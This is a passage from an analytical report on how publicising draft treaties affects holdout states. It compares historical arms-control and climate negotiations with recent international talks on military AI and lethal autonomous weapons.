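Studies of ratification have the same limitation, since they begin with a finished text. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that governments were more likely to ratify major human rights treaties when more of their neighbours had done so. She thought some ratified without meaning to comply, because they did not want to stand out. Her finding is evidence that visible membership can put pressure on a holdout. But neighbours also share allies, donors and political upheavals, any of which could lead them to ratify at about the same time. A government can also ignore a human rights treaty with few consequences, whereas an AI treaty with inspections would be much harder to join for appearances alone.

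## Historical cases from 1921 to 2014

Diplomatic papers sometimes record why a government changed its position, which datasets of negotiations seldom do. Seven well-known negotiations allow at least a rough comparison of the holdout's position before and after the publicity, though the archives are much richer for the 1920s and 1940s than for the recent climate talks.

### Hughes's plan at the Washington Conference, 1921

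After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the middle of a recession. President Warren Harding wanted a large navy, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for talks on limiting naval building, and he invited the other powers to Washington. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, worked out the American plan with a few advisers and kept it secret. On 12 November 1921, when the delegates expected a welcome speech, Hughes read out a detailed proposal in front of journalists from around the world. He named the ships each country should scrap or stop building, starting with 30 American ones. The plan would leave the United States, Britain and Japan with capital ships in the ratio 10:10:6.

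Hughes had already considered how publicity might affect Japan after Tokyo hesitated in July to discuss Far Eastern questions at the conference. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, he observed that the press knew the other powers had accepted, so Japan's "holding aloof" would almost surely turn opinion against it. In a Columbia University thesis, Raza (2022) argued that the administration set out to use the American press as a tool of foreign policy. Assigning blame was also part of the plan. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the offer, but thought a refusal would make them responsible for the failure.

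Accounts of Japan's position before the speech differ. Its navy had wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength since 1907, according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). The difference between 60 and 70 per cent mattered because Japanese planners believed that the American fleet needed a superiority of three to two to fight its way across the Pacific. The United States would have 1.43 tons of capital ships for every Japanese ton at 70 per cent, slightly less than it needed, and 1.67 tons at 60 per cent. In July 1921 a special navy committee declared that Japan "absolutely" required 70 per cent or more.

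The navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, ignored the committee's paper. He had admitted to a parliamentary subcommittee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with American shipbuilding, and by 1921 the navy was taking almost a third of the national budget. As Japan's chief delegate in Washington, he was astonished by Hughes's speech but decided at once that Japan had to accept the proposal. His naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), was just as certain that Japan should refuse.

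Within days the minister had accepted the plan in principle while reserving the right to suggest changes (The Spectator, 1921). He then told the press that Japan wanted "slightly greater than 60 percent". In a telegram, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes replied through his ambassador in Tokyo that a higher ratio would be "virtually a rejection of the entire proposal" and that Japan's existing strength, including ships under construction, was closer to half of America's. The Japanese demand was milder than what the navy had wanted all along, so it was not a hardening of Japan's position. But both governments had now stated their positions publicly, which would make it harder for either to move.

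They resolved this in private. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* quotes minutes of a meeting on 2 December, which record Katō telling Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he did not want to argue about technicalities. He asked instead how he could justify 60 per cent to his own people. Scrapping the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just joined the fleet, would be especially unpopular. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered a similar freeze on several Japanese islands. Hughes would consider this only if Japan accepted the naval plan and a wider treaty on the Pacific.

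Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage and got a freeze on fortifications that excluded Hawaii. It also kept the *Mutsu*, and in exchange the United States kept two ships of its *Maryland* class and Britain could build two new ones, as The Spectator reported on 24 December. The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. At 70 per cent Japan would have had 367,500, a difference of about one and a half of the largest ships the treaty permitted. The freeze probably mattered more to Japan than those ships, since without strong forward bases the American fleet would struggle to fight in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to it, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases.

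Hughes also had an advantage unrelated to publicity, because American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. On 2 December they decoded an instruction of 28 November that authorised Katō to accept the American ratio if pressed, according to the NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. Hughes could then insist on 60 per cent with little risk. He had already been insisting on it for two weeks, so codebreaking can explain why he held out in December but not why he first took that position. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) judged the decoded messages to be of "mixed importance", because some arrived late and repeated what was already in the newspapers. A press report from Tokyo dated 3 December, in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, described much the same instruction and added that Katō was to seek limits on fortifications.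 If the report was accurate, Tokyo wanted the freeze in return for accepting the ratio before Katō raised it with Hughes.

Fear of isolation also mattered. In early December the American ambassador, Warren, reported that Japan's foreign minister, Uchida, had told the Privy Council that the other powers would stand together and that Japan "must not be isolated". Warren also reported that Uchida had taken the question of the ratio away from the naval experts and treated it as one part of a general settlement (*The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*).

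Publicity seems to have helped, mainly by giving Katō, a minister who already wanted to stop the arms race, an offer that his admirals could not easily block. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, Ernest May described the admirals at the conference as powerless against the sudden popularity of Hughes's proposal. But Katō's recorded doubts about the race go back to 1919, so a private offer on the same terms might also have won him over.

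France reacted to the plan differently. In mid-December its delegates claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, twice the total tonnage the treaty eventually allowed France. The prime minister, Aristide Briand, gave way on battleships within days of a direct appeal from Hughes, but France refused limits on submarines and cruisers.

The Japanese navy's resentment lasted much longer. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, a tearful Katō Kanji declared that war with America had begun. A 1923 navy study that reflected his views concluded that Japan should negotiate before any future conference and rally public opinion at home behind its delegates. Asada also writes that the defence policy revised that year treated war with the United States as inevitable sooner or later. The treaty's terms would probably have angered these officers however Hughes had presented them, but they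 also resented his surprise announcement and learned from it how to use publicity themselves.

Japan's quick acceptance also caused trouble later. In 1929, when the powers were preparing a conference on smaller warships, the Japanese ambassador told Secretary of State Henry Stimson that his country's delegates had expressed only general agreement in 1921, because they could have taken no other position so soon after what he called Hughes's "bombshell". Stimson had already proposed that nobody announce a detailed position in the opening speeches at the new conference. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, he explained that if they did, each country's newspapers would "dig in" and make compromise much harder. He thought conditions had been different in 1921.

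### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States used a similar opening in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In March the State Department had published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority to control the dangerous stages of atomic energy production. The report left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added them. According to OSTI's *International Control*, he insisted that violations bring "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He announced this on 14 June in a speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission.

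Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The two governments disagreed mainly about sequence. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would give up its bombs in stages as international controls took effect, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a ban first.

Before Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union had agreed to help set up the commission, so it was at least willing to talk. But in August 1945, ten months before the speech, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Gromyko's counterproposal also came too quickly to be good evidence of a change of mind, since Soviet officials had probably been working on it already.

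The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the shift through cables from Stalin's papers. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, complained that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later.

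Public criticism seems to have pushed the Soviet Union into accepting inspection in principle, so the Atomic Archive's verdict that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech is slightly too strong. The Soviet Union gave up little, because the inspectors would belong to the Security Council system, where it had a veto. On 14 December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that included most of the wording Molotov wanted. At the end of the month, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

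The American position also became rigid. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* complained that Baruch treated the slightest suggestion of change as "an outrage and a sacrilege" and wanted immediate approval when Gromyko asked for time to think. Stalin faced little comparable pressure from his own public. Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Soviet coverage mentioned other delegations' approval of the American proposals but then quoted most of Gromyko's speech.

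Stalin's determination to have a bomb explains the outcome better than publicity does. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons. If Gromyko was right, private talks would have failed too. The public contest may still have made both sides less inclined to look for smaller agreements, but the cables do not show whether it did.

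As in 1921, the United States was the leading power and began with a detailed public plan. But Hughes had offered to scrap American ships at the same time as everyone else's, and the deal would save Japan money it badly needed. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and forgo a bomb while the United States kept its own until the controls worked. Hughes had also left room for a private bargain over fortifications, and Baruch offered Stalin nothing similar.

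### Canada's deadline for a landmine treaty, 1996–97

Canada had far less power than the United States, and used publicity mainly to escape other countries' vetoes. In May 1996, a UN conference agreed on new restrictions on landmines but not on a ban. In October, 50 governments that supported a ban in some form met in Ottawa, with 24 more observing. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The treaty had no text yet, and many of the diplomats had no warning of the deadline.

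The United States, Britain, France, Australia and Japan preferred to negotiate on anti-personnel mines in the UN Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where Russia, China and other mine producers would take part. The Conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Canada and its partners, including Austria, Norway and South Africa, held their own meetings instead. Under the rules of the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could decide disputed questions. In December, 122 states signed a treaty that prohibited the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

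By June 1997 Britain and France had both changed position, and they supported a declaration in Brussels calling for a complete ban on landmines. Britain had elected a Labour government in May on a manifesto that promised a ban, and France had also just changed its government. Elections therefore explain much of the timing, though the deadline gave the new ministers a treaty to join. Australia and Japan are better evidence for the effect of the deadline, because neither had a comparable change of government in 1997 and both decided to sign only in the last months. But other events may also have influenced them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had been building support for years, the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in August drew enormous attention to a cause she had championed, and the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in October.

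The United States joined the Oslo talks late and asked for an exception for mines in Korea, a long delay before some of the obligations took effect, and permission to keep certain mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other delegations, which already had a draft text and a signing date, refused. President Bill Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign, but he set target dates for ending American use of these mines. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out as well. They had opposed a total ban before Axworthy spoke, so their refusal was not a hardening of their position.

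Signing was easy for a state with few mines and no tense border. The deadline made it embarrassing to put off an easy decision, and the move away from consensus meant that reluctant governments could no longer delay everybody else. Neither helped persuade governments that thought they needed mines. An AI treaty with the same result could attract well over a hundred signatures but not those of the few countries that matter most.

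### The US–China climate announcement, 2014

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, the leaders of the two largest emitters, announced in Beijing the national targets they meant to bring to the Paris climate conference a year later. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and it would raise the share of non-fossil energy to about 20 per cent by then. Officials had negotiated the announcement quietly for most of the year. The bilateral understanding was complete when it became public, but the Paris Agreement was still being negotiated, and every other country was still deciding what to offer.

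The clearest sign of the Beijing statement's influence is that later climate texts repeated its wording. Negotiators had argued for two decades about how far developing countries should share the obligations of rich ones. The statement kept the old formula of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed duties to change as countries developed. The Lima climate conference used the same addition a month later and the Paris Agreement used it too, which is hard to explain without the Beijing statement.

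The effect of Obama and Xi's November 2014 announcement on other countries' targets is much less certain. By 1 October 2015, 147 parties to the UN climate convention, which produced about 86 per cent of global emissions, had submitted national plans, according to the convention's secretariat. But governments had already agreed in Warsaw in 2013 to prepare such plans. The European Union had announced in October 2014 that it would cut emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030, so the announcement cannot have caused that target.

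Australia and India were closer to being holdouts. Tony Abbott's Australian government had just abolished the carbon price and had tried to keep climate change off the main agenda of the G20 summit in Brisbane, which opened three days after the Beijing announcement. In August 2015 it adopted a target of cutting emissions to 26–28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, the same range that the United States had set for 2025. Australia may have copied the American range, although it would have had to submit some target in any case.

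India was more resistant. In January 2015, with Obama beside him in Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that the agreement between the United States and China put no pressure on India. He may have been sincere, or he may have wanted to avoid appearing to follow two larger powers. That October, India submitted a plan to reduce emissions per unit of economic output by 33–35 per cent from 2005 to 2030, but it set no date for emissions to peak, which was the Chinese commitment that outsiders had most wanted India to copy.

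The Paris Agreement's targets were voluntary, so its members also took on lighter obligations than rich countries had under the earlier Kyoto Protocol. Cheaper renewable energy and a year of French diplomacy helped too. The Beijing announcement probably removed one excuse for staying out, since governments could no longer say that the two largest emitters were refusing to act. But it seems unlikely that many governments would have rejected such a flexible agreement without the announcement.

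### The Anglo-French naval compromise, 1928

In 1928 newspapers got hold of a naval agreement between Britain and France before the two governments had finished explaining it. At a naval conference in Geneva the year before, the United States and Britain had failed to agree on cruisers. The Americans wanted large ones of 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, to operate across the Pacific. The British wanted many smaller ones with six-inch guns, to protect their trade routes. The compromise Britain then reached with France would limit large cruisers and submarines but leave small ones unrestricted. In return, Britain stopped insisting that limits on armies should count trained reservists, of whom France had many.

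Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons on 30 July that the two governments had reached a compromise, but he did not give its terms. London informed Washington of the naval terms soon afterwards. On 21 September, William Randolph Hearst's newspapers published a confidential French diplomatic letter about the deal, including the part about reservists. A week later the United States formally rejected the compromise, mainly because it would restrict the ships America needed but not those Britain and France preferred.

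The American government would almost certainly have refused even without the leak, although the timing makes the leak look decisive. Washington already had the naval terms and had opposed the same idea in Geneva. The House of Representatives had passed a bill for 15 large cruisers in March 1928, four months before Chamberlain spoke.

The leak added suspicion because the proposal, which two allies had prepared in private and then described incompletely, looked like a plot. British opposition politicians attacked it as fiercely as the Americans did. President Calvin Coolidge used his Armistice Day speech in November to criticise European attitudes and defend American naval needs, and the Senate passed the cruiser bill in February 1929. The Anglo-French affair may have made the bill easier for some senators to support, but the House had passed it before the leak, so it was not simply a response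 to the leak. Britain dropped the compromise.

This hardening did not last. A new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, and a new American president, Herbert Hoover, settled much of the cruiser dispute in preparatory talks in 1929, and their governments signed a treaty in London the following year. Stimson gave his advice against detailed opening announcements during those preparations.

### The Danish text, 2009

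On 8 December 2009, the second day of the Copenhagen climate conference, *The Guardian* published the "Danish text", a draft agreement that Denmark, the host, had written and shown to only a limited group of governments. Many developing countries wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol, which placed binding emissions limits only on rich countries. The draft appeared to replace this division with a single agreement in which poorer countries would also have commitments.

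Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the G77, the main group of developing countries, denounced the text and the way Denmark had produced it. The UN's climate chief, Yvo de Boer, replied that the text was an informal paper for consultation and that only the official negotiating texts counted. When the Danish government tried to introduce a compromise in the second week, several developing countries objected that it was again imposing a text from above. The leak seems to have damaged Denmark's ability to act as a neutral chair, which is worse for a sponsor than ordinary bad publicity.

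Most of the disagreement predated the publication of the Danish draft on 8 December. In early November, African delegations boycotted some sessions of the preparatory talks in Barcelona because they thought rich countries were offering too little under Kyoto. At the end of that month, Brazil, South Africa, India and China met in Beijing, agreed on their own draft and discussed walking out together if rich countries crossed certain lines. They were preparing for a Danish proposal, so the Danish draft may have influenced them, but its later publication could not have.

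The leak also did not keep the large developing countries from making a deal. On 18 December Obama settled the main terms of the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of the same four countries. A few states, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, prevented the conference from adopting it, so the delegates only "took note" of it. These states complained about secret talks among a few leaders, much as others had complained about the Danish text. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with the accord, so the refusal in Copenhagen did not last for most of the G77.

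Without the leak, the smaller countries would still have learned of the draft when Denmark presented it. They might then have become angry later in the conference, with less time to repair the damage, or Denmark might have revised the text before presenting it. The public record doesn't show which is more likely, and most of the governments' internal papers are still closed.

### Missile controls announced complete, 1987

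Unlike Hughes and Axworthy, the founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime announced their agreement only after finishing it. Seven industrial countries, led by the United States, spent several years negotiating common limits on missile technology exports and announced the guidelines on 16 April 1987. The strictest limits applied to missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. The regime is not a treaty, and each member applies it through its own export laws.

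Secrecy suited this group because its members already made much of the relevant technology and needed nobody else's consent. An early announcement might also have encouraged customers to buy before the rules took effect. Outsiders could neither block the guidelines nor bargain over them in 1987, though India condemned the regime as discriminatory.

Many states eventually joined or agreed to follow the guidelines. Membership had grown from seven to about 25 by the end of 1993. The Soviet Union endorsed the guidelines in 1990, and Russia became a member in 1995. China had no part in drafting the guidelines but promised in writing in February 1992 to observe them. The United States had imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales and offered to lift them before China made this promise, and it imposed sanctions again in 1993 over transfers to Pakistan. China applied for membership in 2004, but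 the members did not admit it. India joined in 2016, as part of a broader effort to gain access to technology after its nuclear agreement with the United States.

The private negotiations kept outsiders from weakening the text before the founders had agreed on it, but did not prevent resentment. The later accessions took up to 29 years and a great deal of outside pressure. They owe more to sanctions, access to technology and the end of the Cold War than to secrecy or the manner of the announcement. A similar group that had published its drafts might have gained the same members for the same reasons.

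### Comparing the cases

| Case | Form of publicity | Holdout | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921 | Surprise public plan | Rival at the talks: Japan | Accepted the ratio in return for a freeze on fortifications | Cost of the arms race |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Public plan | Rival: Soviet Union | Counterproposal and small shift on inspection; no agreement | Stalin's bomb programme |
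| Landmines, 1996–97 | Signing deadline | Hesitant allies; major military powers | Many allies joined; most major military powers stayed out | Elections, campaigning and low cost to most signatories |
| US–China climate announcement, 2014 | Joint statement of targets | Other participants in the Paris talks | Wider participation; India set no peak date | Flexible terms and an existing timetable |
| Anglo-French compromise, 1928 | Partial announcement, then leak | Naval competitor: United States | Rejected; more suspicion | Earlier dispute over cruisers |
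| Danish text, 2009 | Leaked draft | Developing countries at the talks | Less trust in the host; later partial deal | Earlier dispute over Kyoto |
| Missile controls, 1987 | Announced when complete | Outside suppliers and buyers | Protest, then gradual accession | Sanctions and access to technology |

Publicity did not clearly turn a firm refusal into acceptance, or willingness into refusal, in any of these cases. The holdout's earlier position usually explains most of what it did. Publicity had more visible effects on governments that were divided or undecided, such as Japan's in 1921, and on how much room the sponsor had left to manoeuvre. Stimson, who had to negotiate after both the Hughes speech and the 1928 leak, evidently thought the effect on the sponsor was more dangerous.

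The seven cases show that publicity does not always harden a rival, since Japan signed, and that a detailed public plan does not always move one, since such a plan failed to move the Soviet Union. They cannot provide a success rate, because historians have written mostly about negotiations that ended in a famous treaty or quarrel, and little about proposals that governments announced and everybody then ignored. Both leaks happened during disputes that were already bitter, and the one private negotiation was among countries that largely agreed. The number of successes also depends on the measure. The landmine treaty gained more signatures than anything Hughes achieved, but every major naval power took part in Hughes's negotiations and agreed to scrap or stop building ships.

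## International AI texts and the states that stayed out

Since 2023, governments have published several international texts on AI while still seeking states to join them. Most of the drafts are dated, and many of the votes and signatures are public. It is therefore fairly easy to tell whether a holdout accepted the text, the sponsors rewrote it to suit the holdout, or neither side changed its position, but harder to establish why.

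### The Political Declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of practices that it hoped other governments would endorse. One provision was that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment together with France and the United Kingdom, so the provision added no new commitment for it.

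The United States had removed the provision by November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the explanation that Bonnie Jenkins, an American under secretary of state, gave at the United Nations. She said that many governments had welcomed the provision, but consultations had shown that the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. The United States removed it so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for states that might endorse the rest.

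Sponsors seldom admit so openly that they rewrote a published text to attract holdouts. It is less clear which holdouts Washington had in mind. Lawfare treated China as one of the states that balked but could not identify the others. It suggested that China had nothing to gain by agreeing, since the United States had already committed itself, and that reactive devaluation (discounting a proposal because a rival made it) may also have contributed. A newspaper reported that the US and Chinese presidents would make a similar pledge at their November 2023 summit, but they did not. They did jointly affirm human control of nuclear decisions a year later, so China probably did not object to the principle.

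About 30 countries had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and the State Department listed 58 in late November 2024. China and Russia were not among them. These figures cannot show how many governments would have endorsed the February version. Nearly all the endorsers lack nuclear weapons, so the provision would not have restricted them, although some may have been reluctant to take a position on an ally's arsenal.

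Publishing the first version exposed the provision to objections, but private consultations would probably have produced the same ones. The Biden administration seems to have faced little trouble at home for publicly dropping the provision, which fits Snyder and Borghard's view that leaders can often abandon a stated position without much political damage. The change made the declaration easier to sign but did not bring in either of the main rivals.

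The United States later became a holdout from texts of this kind. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading towards global governance of military AI. In February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, had supported a call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague. At a summit in the same series in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026) lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused.

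The American reversal followed the change of president in January 2025, which explains it much better than how the sponsors publicised the texts. The change also affected the Political Declaration. By 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* was describing the declaration's work to help other countries build expertise as something done "previously", and proposing that the summits take over some of it.

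### The rolling text on autonomous weapons

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapons system can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. In *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty.

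In 2023 the parties gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) three years to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a version dated 8 November 2024, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists others from that November to the following September. Outsiders could therefore follow the draft for almost two years before the experts finished.

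The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. States were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by restricting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make on its own. The draft also called for a new legal review after any significant modification, and for people to consider ethics as well as law.

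The text that the experts agreed in September 2026 was weaker. According to a Human Rights Watch list in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Cypriot summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, it no longer mentioned ethical considerations or the design and development of the weapons. The investigation found that pressure for such changes came mainly from the United States and Russia. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria complained there that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and Brazil regretted that the clear language on prohibitions had been diluted. France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the matters that needed more work.

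Critics also blamed the final session for removing references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version had included these references, but the December 2025 text does not. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, had noticed their absence by January. Unless a later draft restored them, the sponsors had dropped them at least eight months before the last session.

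The holdouts' objections to some of the smaller changes are also on record. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, which might have let states exempt systems meant only to damage equipment. The December draft kept the word, but the other states limited its effect by adding that a system could still be covered if somebody used it without killing anyone.

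OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), by a South Korean campaigner who attended the last session, describes an argument over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control" to come first. Egypt objected that a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. China joined Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Pakistan in favouring the original order, so the major military powers did not act as a bloc. The American order prevailed, but Ireland and Norway secured a new sentence requiring people to judge which measures the law demands and carry them out, however they exercise control.

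The description partly excludes systems that attack a "specific group of targets", and this wording was also disputed. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets" because they feared that a state could treat everyone who matched a data profile, such as people in khaki carrying long objects, as a specific group. They lost, but according to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded an understanding that the phrase means a group that military personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If the system chooses its targets from within a broader category, the description still covers it. The chair's statement closes much of the loophole the campaigners feared, although a government could give it less weight than the text.

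A holdout's consent may commit it to little, as Turkey's statement at the same session shows. Turkey agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and repeated that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

The experts did much of their final bargaining in private. On Friday 4 September, observers arrived to find that only parties to the convention could attend. The chair stopped the clock to keep the meeting officially in session, and talks continued until about three in the morning. Before anyone had published the agreed text, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, then announced on social media that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

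Stasavage's argument about posturing implies that compromise is easier in a closed meeting, and the experts did reach agreement in one. But their mandate was also about to expire, and the sponsors had made large concessions. Over the two years of published drafts, the text changed substantially in the holdouts' favour. The holdouts accepted a common description of the weapons, which the group had failed to agree on for years, and recognised that the law requires human judgement and control.

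### The November 2026 review conference

A review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the experts' report. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa were among the governments that wanted to start negotiating. The Russian delegate said Russia's position was unchanged and there was no convincing argument for new restrictions. India wanted more time to deliberate. The United States asked for several more years of work, mainly on how existing law applies, and did not ask for a treaty. China wanted a mandate that everybody could accept.

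Singapore's delegate gave the best reason for caution, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective unless the states that have these weapons joined it.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed formal negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On 16 November, the opening day, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups join the debate. The objection blocked the agenda and forced delegates to do most of the week's work in informal, closed meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

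*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the proposal through the last days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of events is specific enough to compare with other reports.

| Stage | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
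| Thursday evening | The same, with every important term in brackets and weaker alternatives beside it |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
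| About 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last of these. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish news service. Any state will be able to block that step too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

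Reports agree about Russia's role. It blocked the agenda on Monday and, according to Løvold's account, rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the final hours. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. True or not, this was an effective bargaining position, because nobody in the room could persuade a delegate to exceed instructions set in Moscow.

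The American role is less clear. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach. But HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP article, cites a diplomat who said only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. In response to that idea, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia. The conference president, Julien Thoni, also referred to more than one delegation when he explained the objections to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

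Most likely, both governments opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, and Russia was willing to take the blame for stopping it. The United States may even have compromised on timing. Інше ТВ's *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць» зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Euronews and AFP, gives the preferred US timetable as five years. The United States accepted two, but by then the task no longer committed it to much.

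#### How many states want binding rules

Campaigners and journalists have published very different counts of the treaty's supporters, largely because they were counting different things. A state can vote for a UN resolution without being ready to negotiate on a particular draft. The resolutions also changed. The 2024 resolution set up a meeting in New York, the 2025 resolution asked for the elements to be completed "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves.

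The strictest count covers only states that have said they would negotiate on the rolling text. A joint statement saying this had 42 supporters in September 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the review conference, gives a higher figure for the broader position of supporting a binding instrument.

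| Date | What the figure counts | States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Votes for a UN resolution (3 against, 15 abstaining) | 166 | Human Rights Watch |
| May 2025 | Support for calls to negotiate a treaty | More than 120 | Human Rights Watch |
| September 2025 | Ready to negotiate on the rolling text | 42 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Late 2025 | Votes for a UN resolution looking ahead to negotiation | 156 | Stop Killer Robots |
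| August 2026 | Ready to negotiate on the rolling text | Over 70 | Stop Killer Robots |
| October 2026 | Votes for a UN resolution calling for negotiations (5 against, 9 abstaining) | 163 | The Straits Times |
| November 2026 | Support for a binding instrument at the review conference | 98 | Stop Killer Robots |

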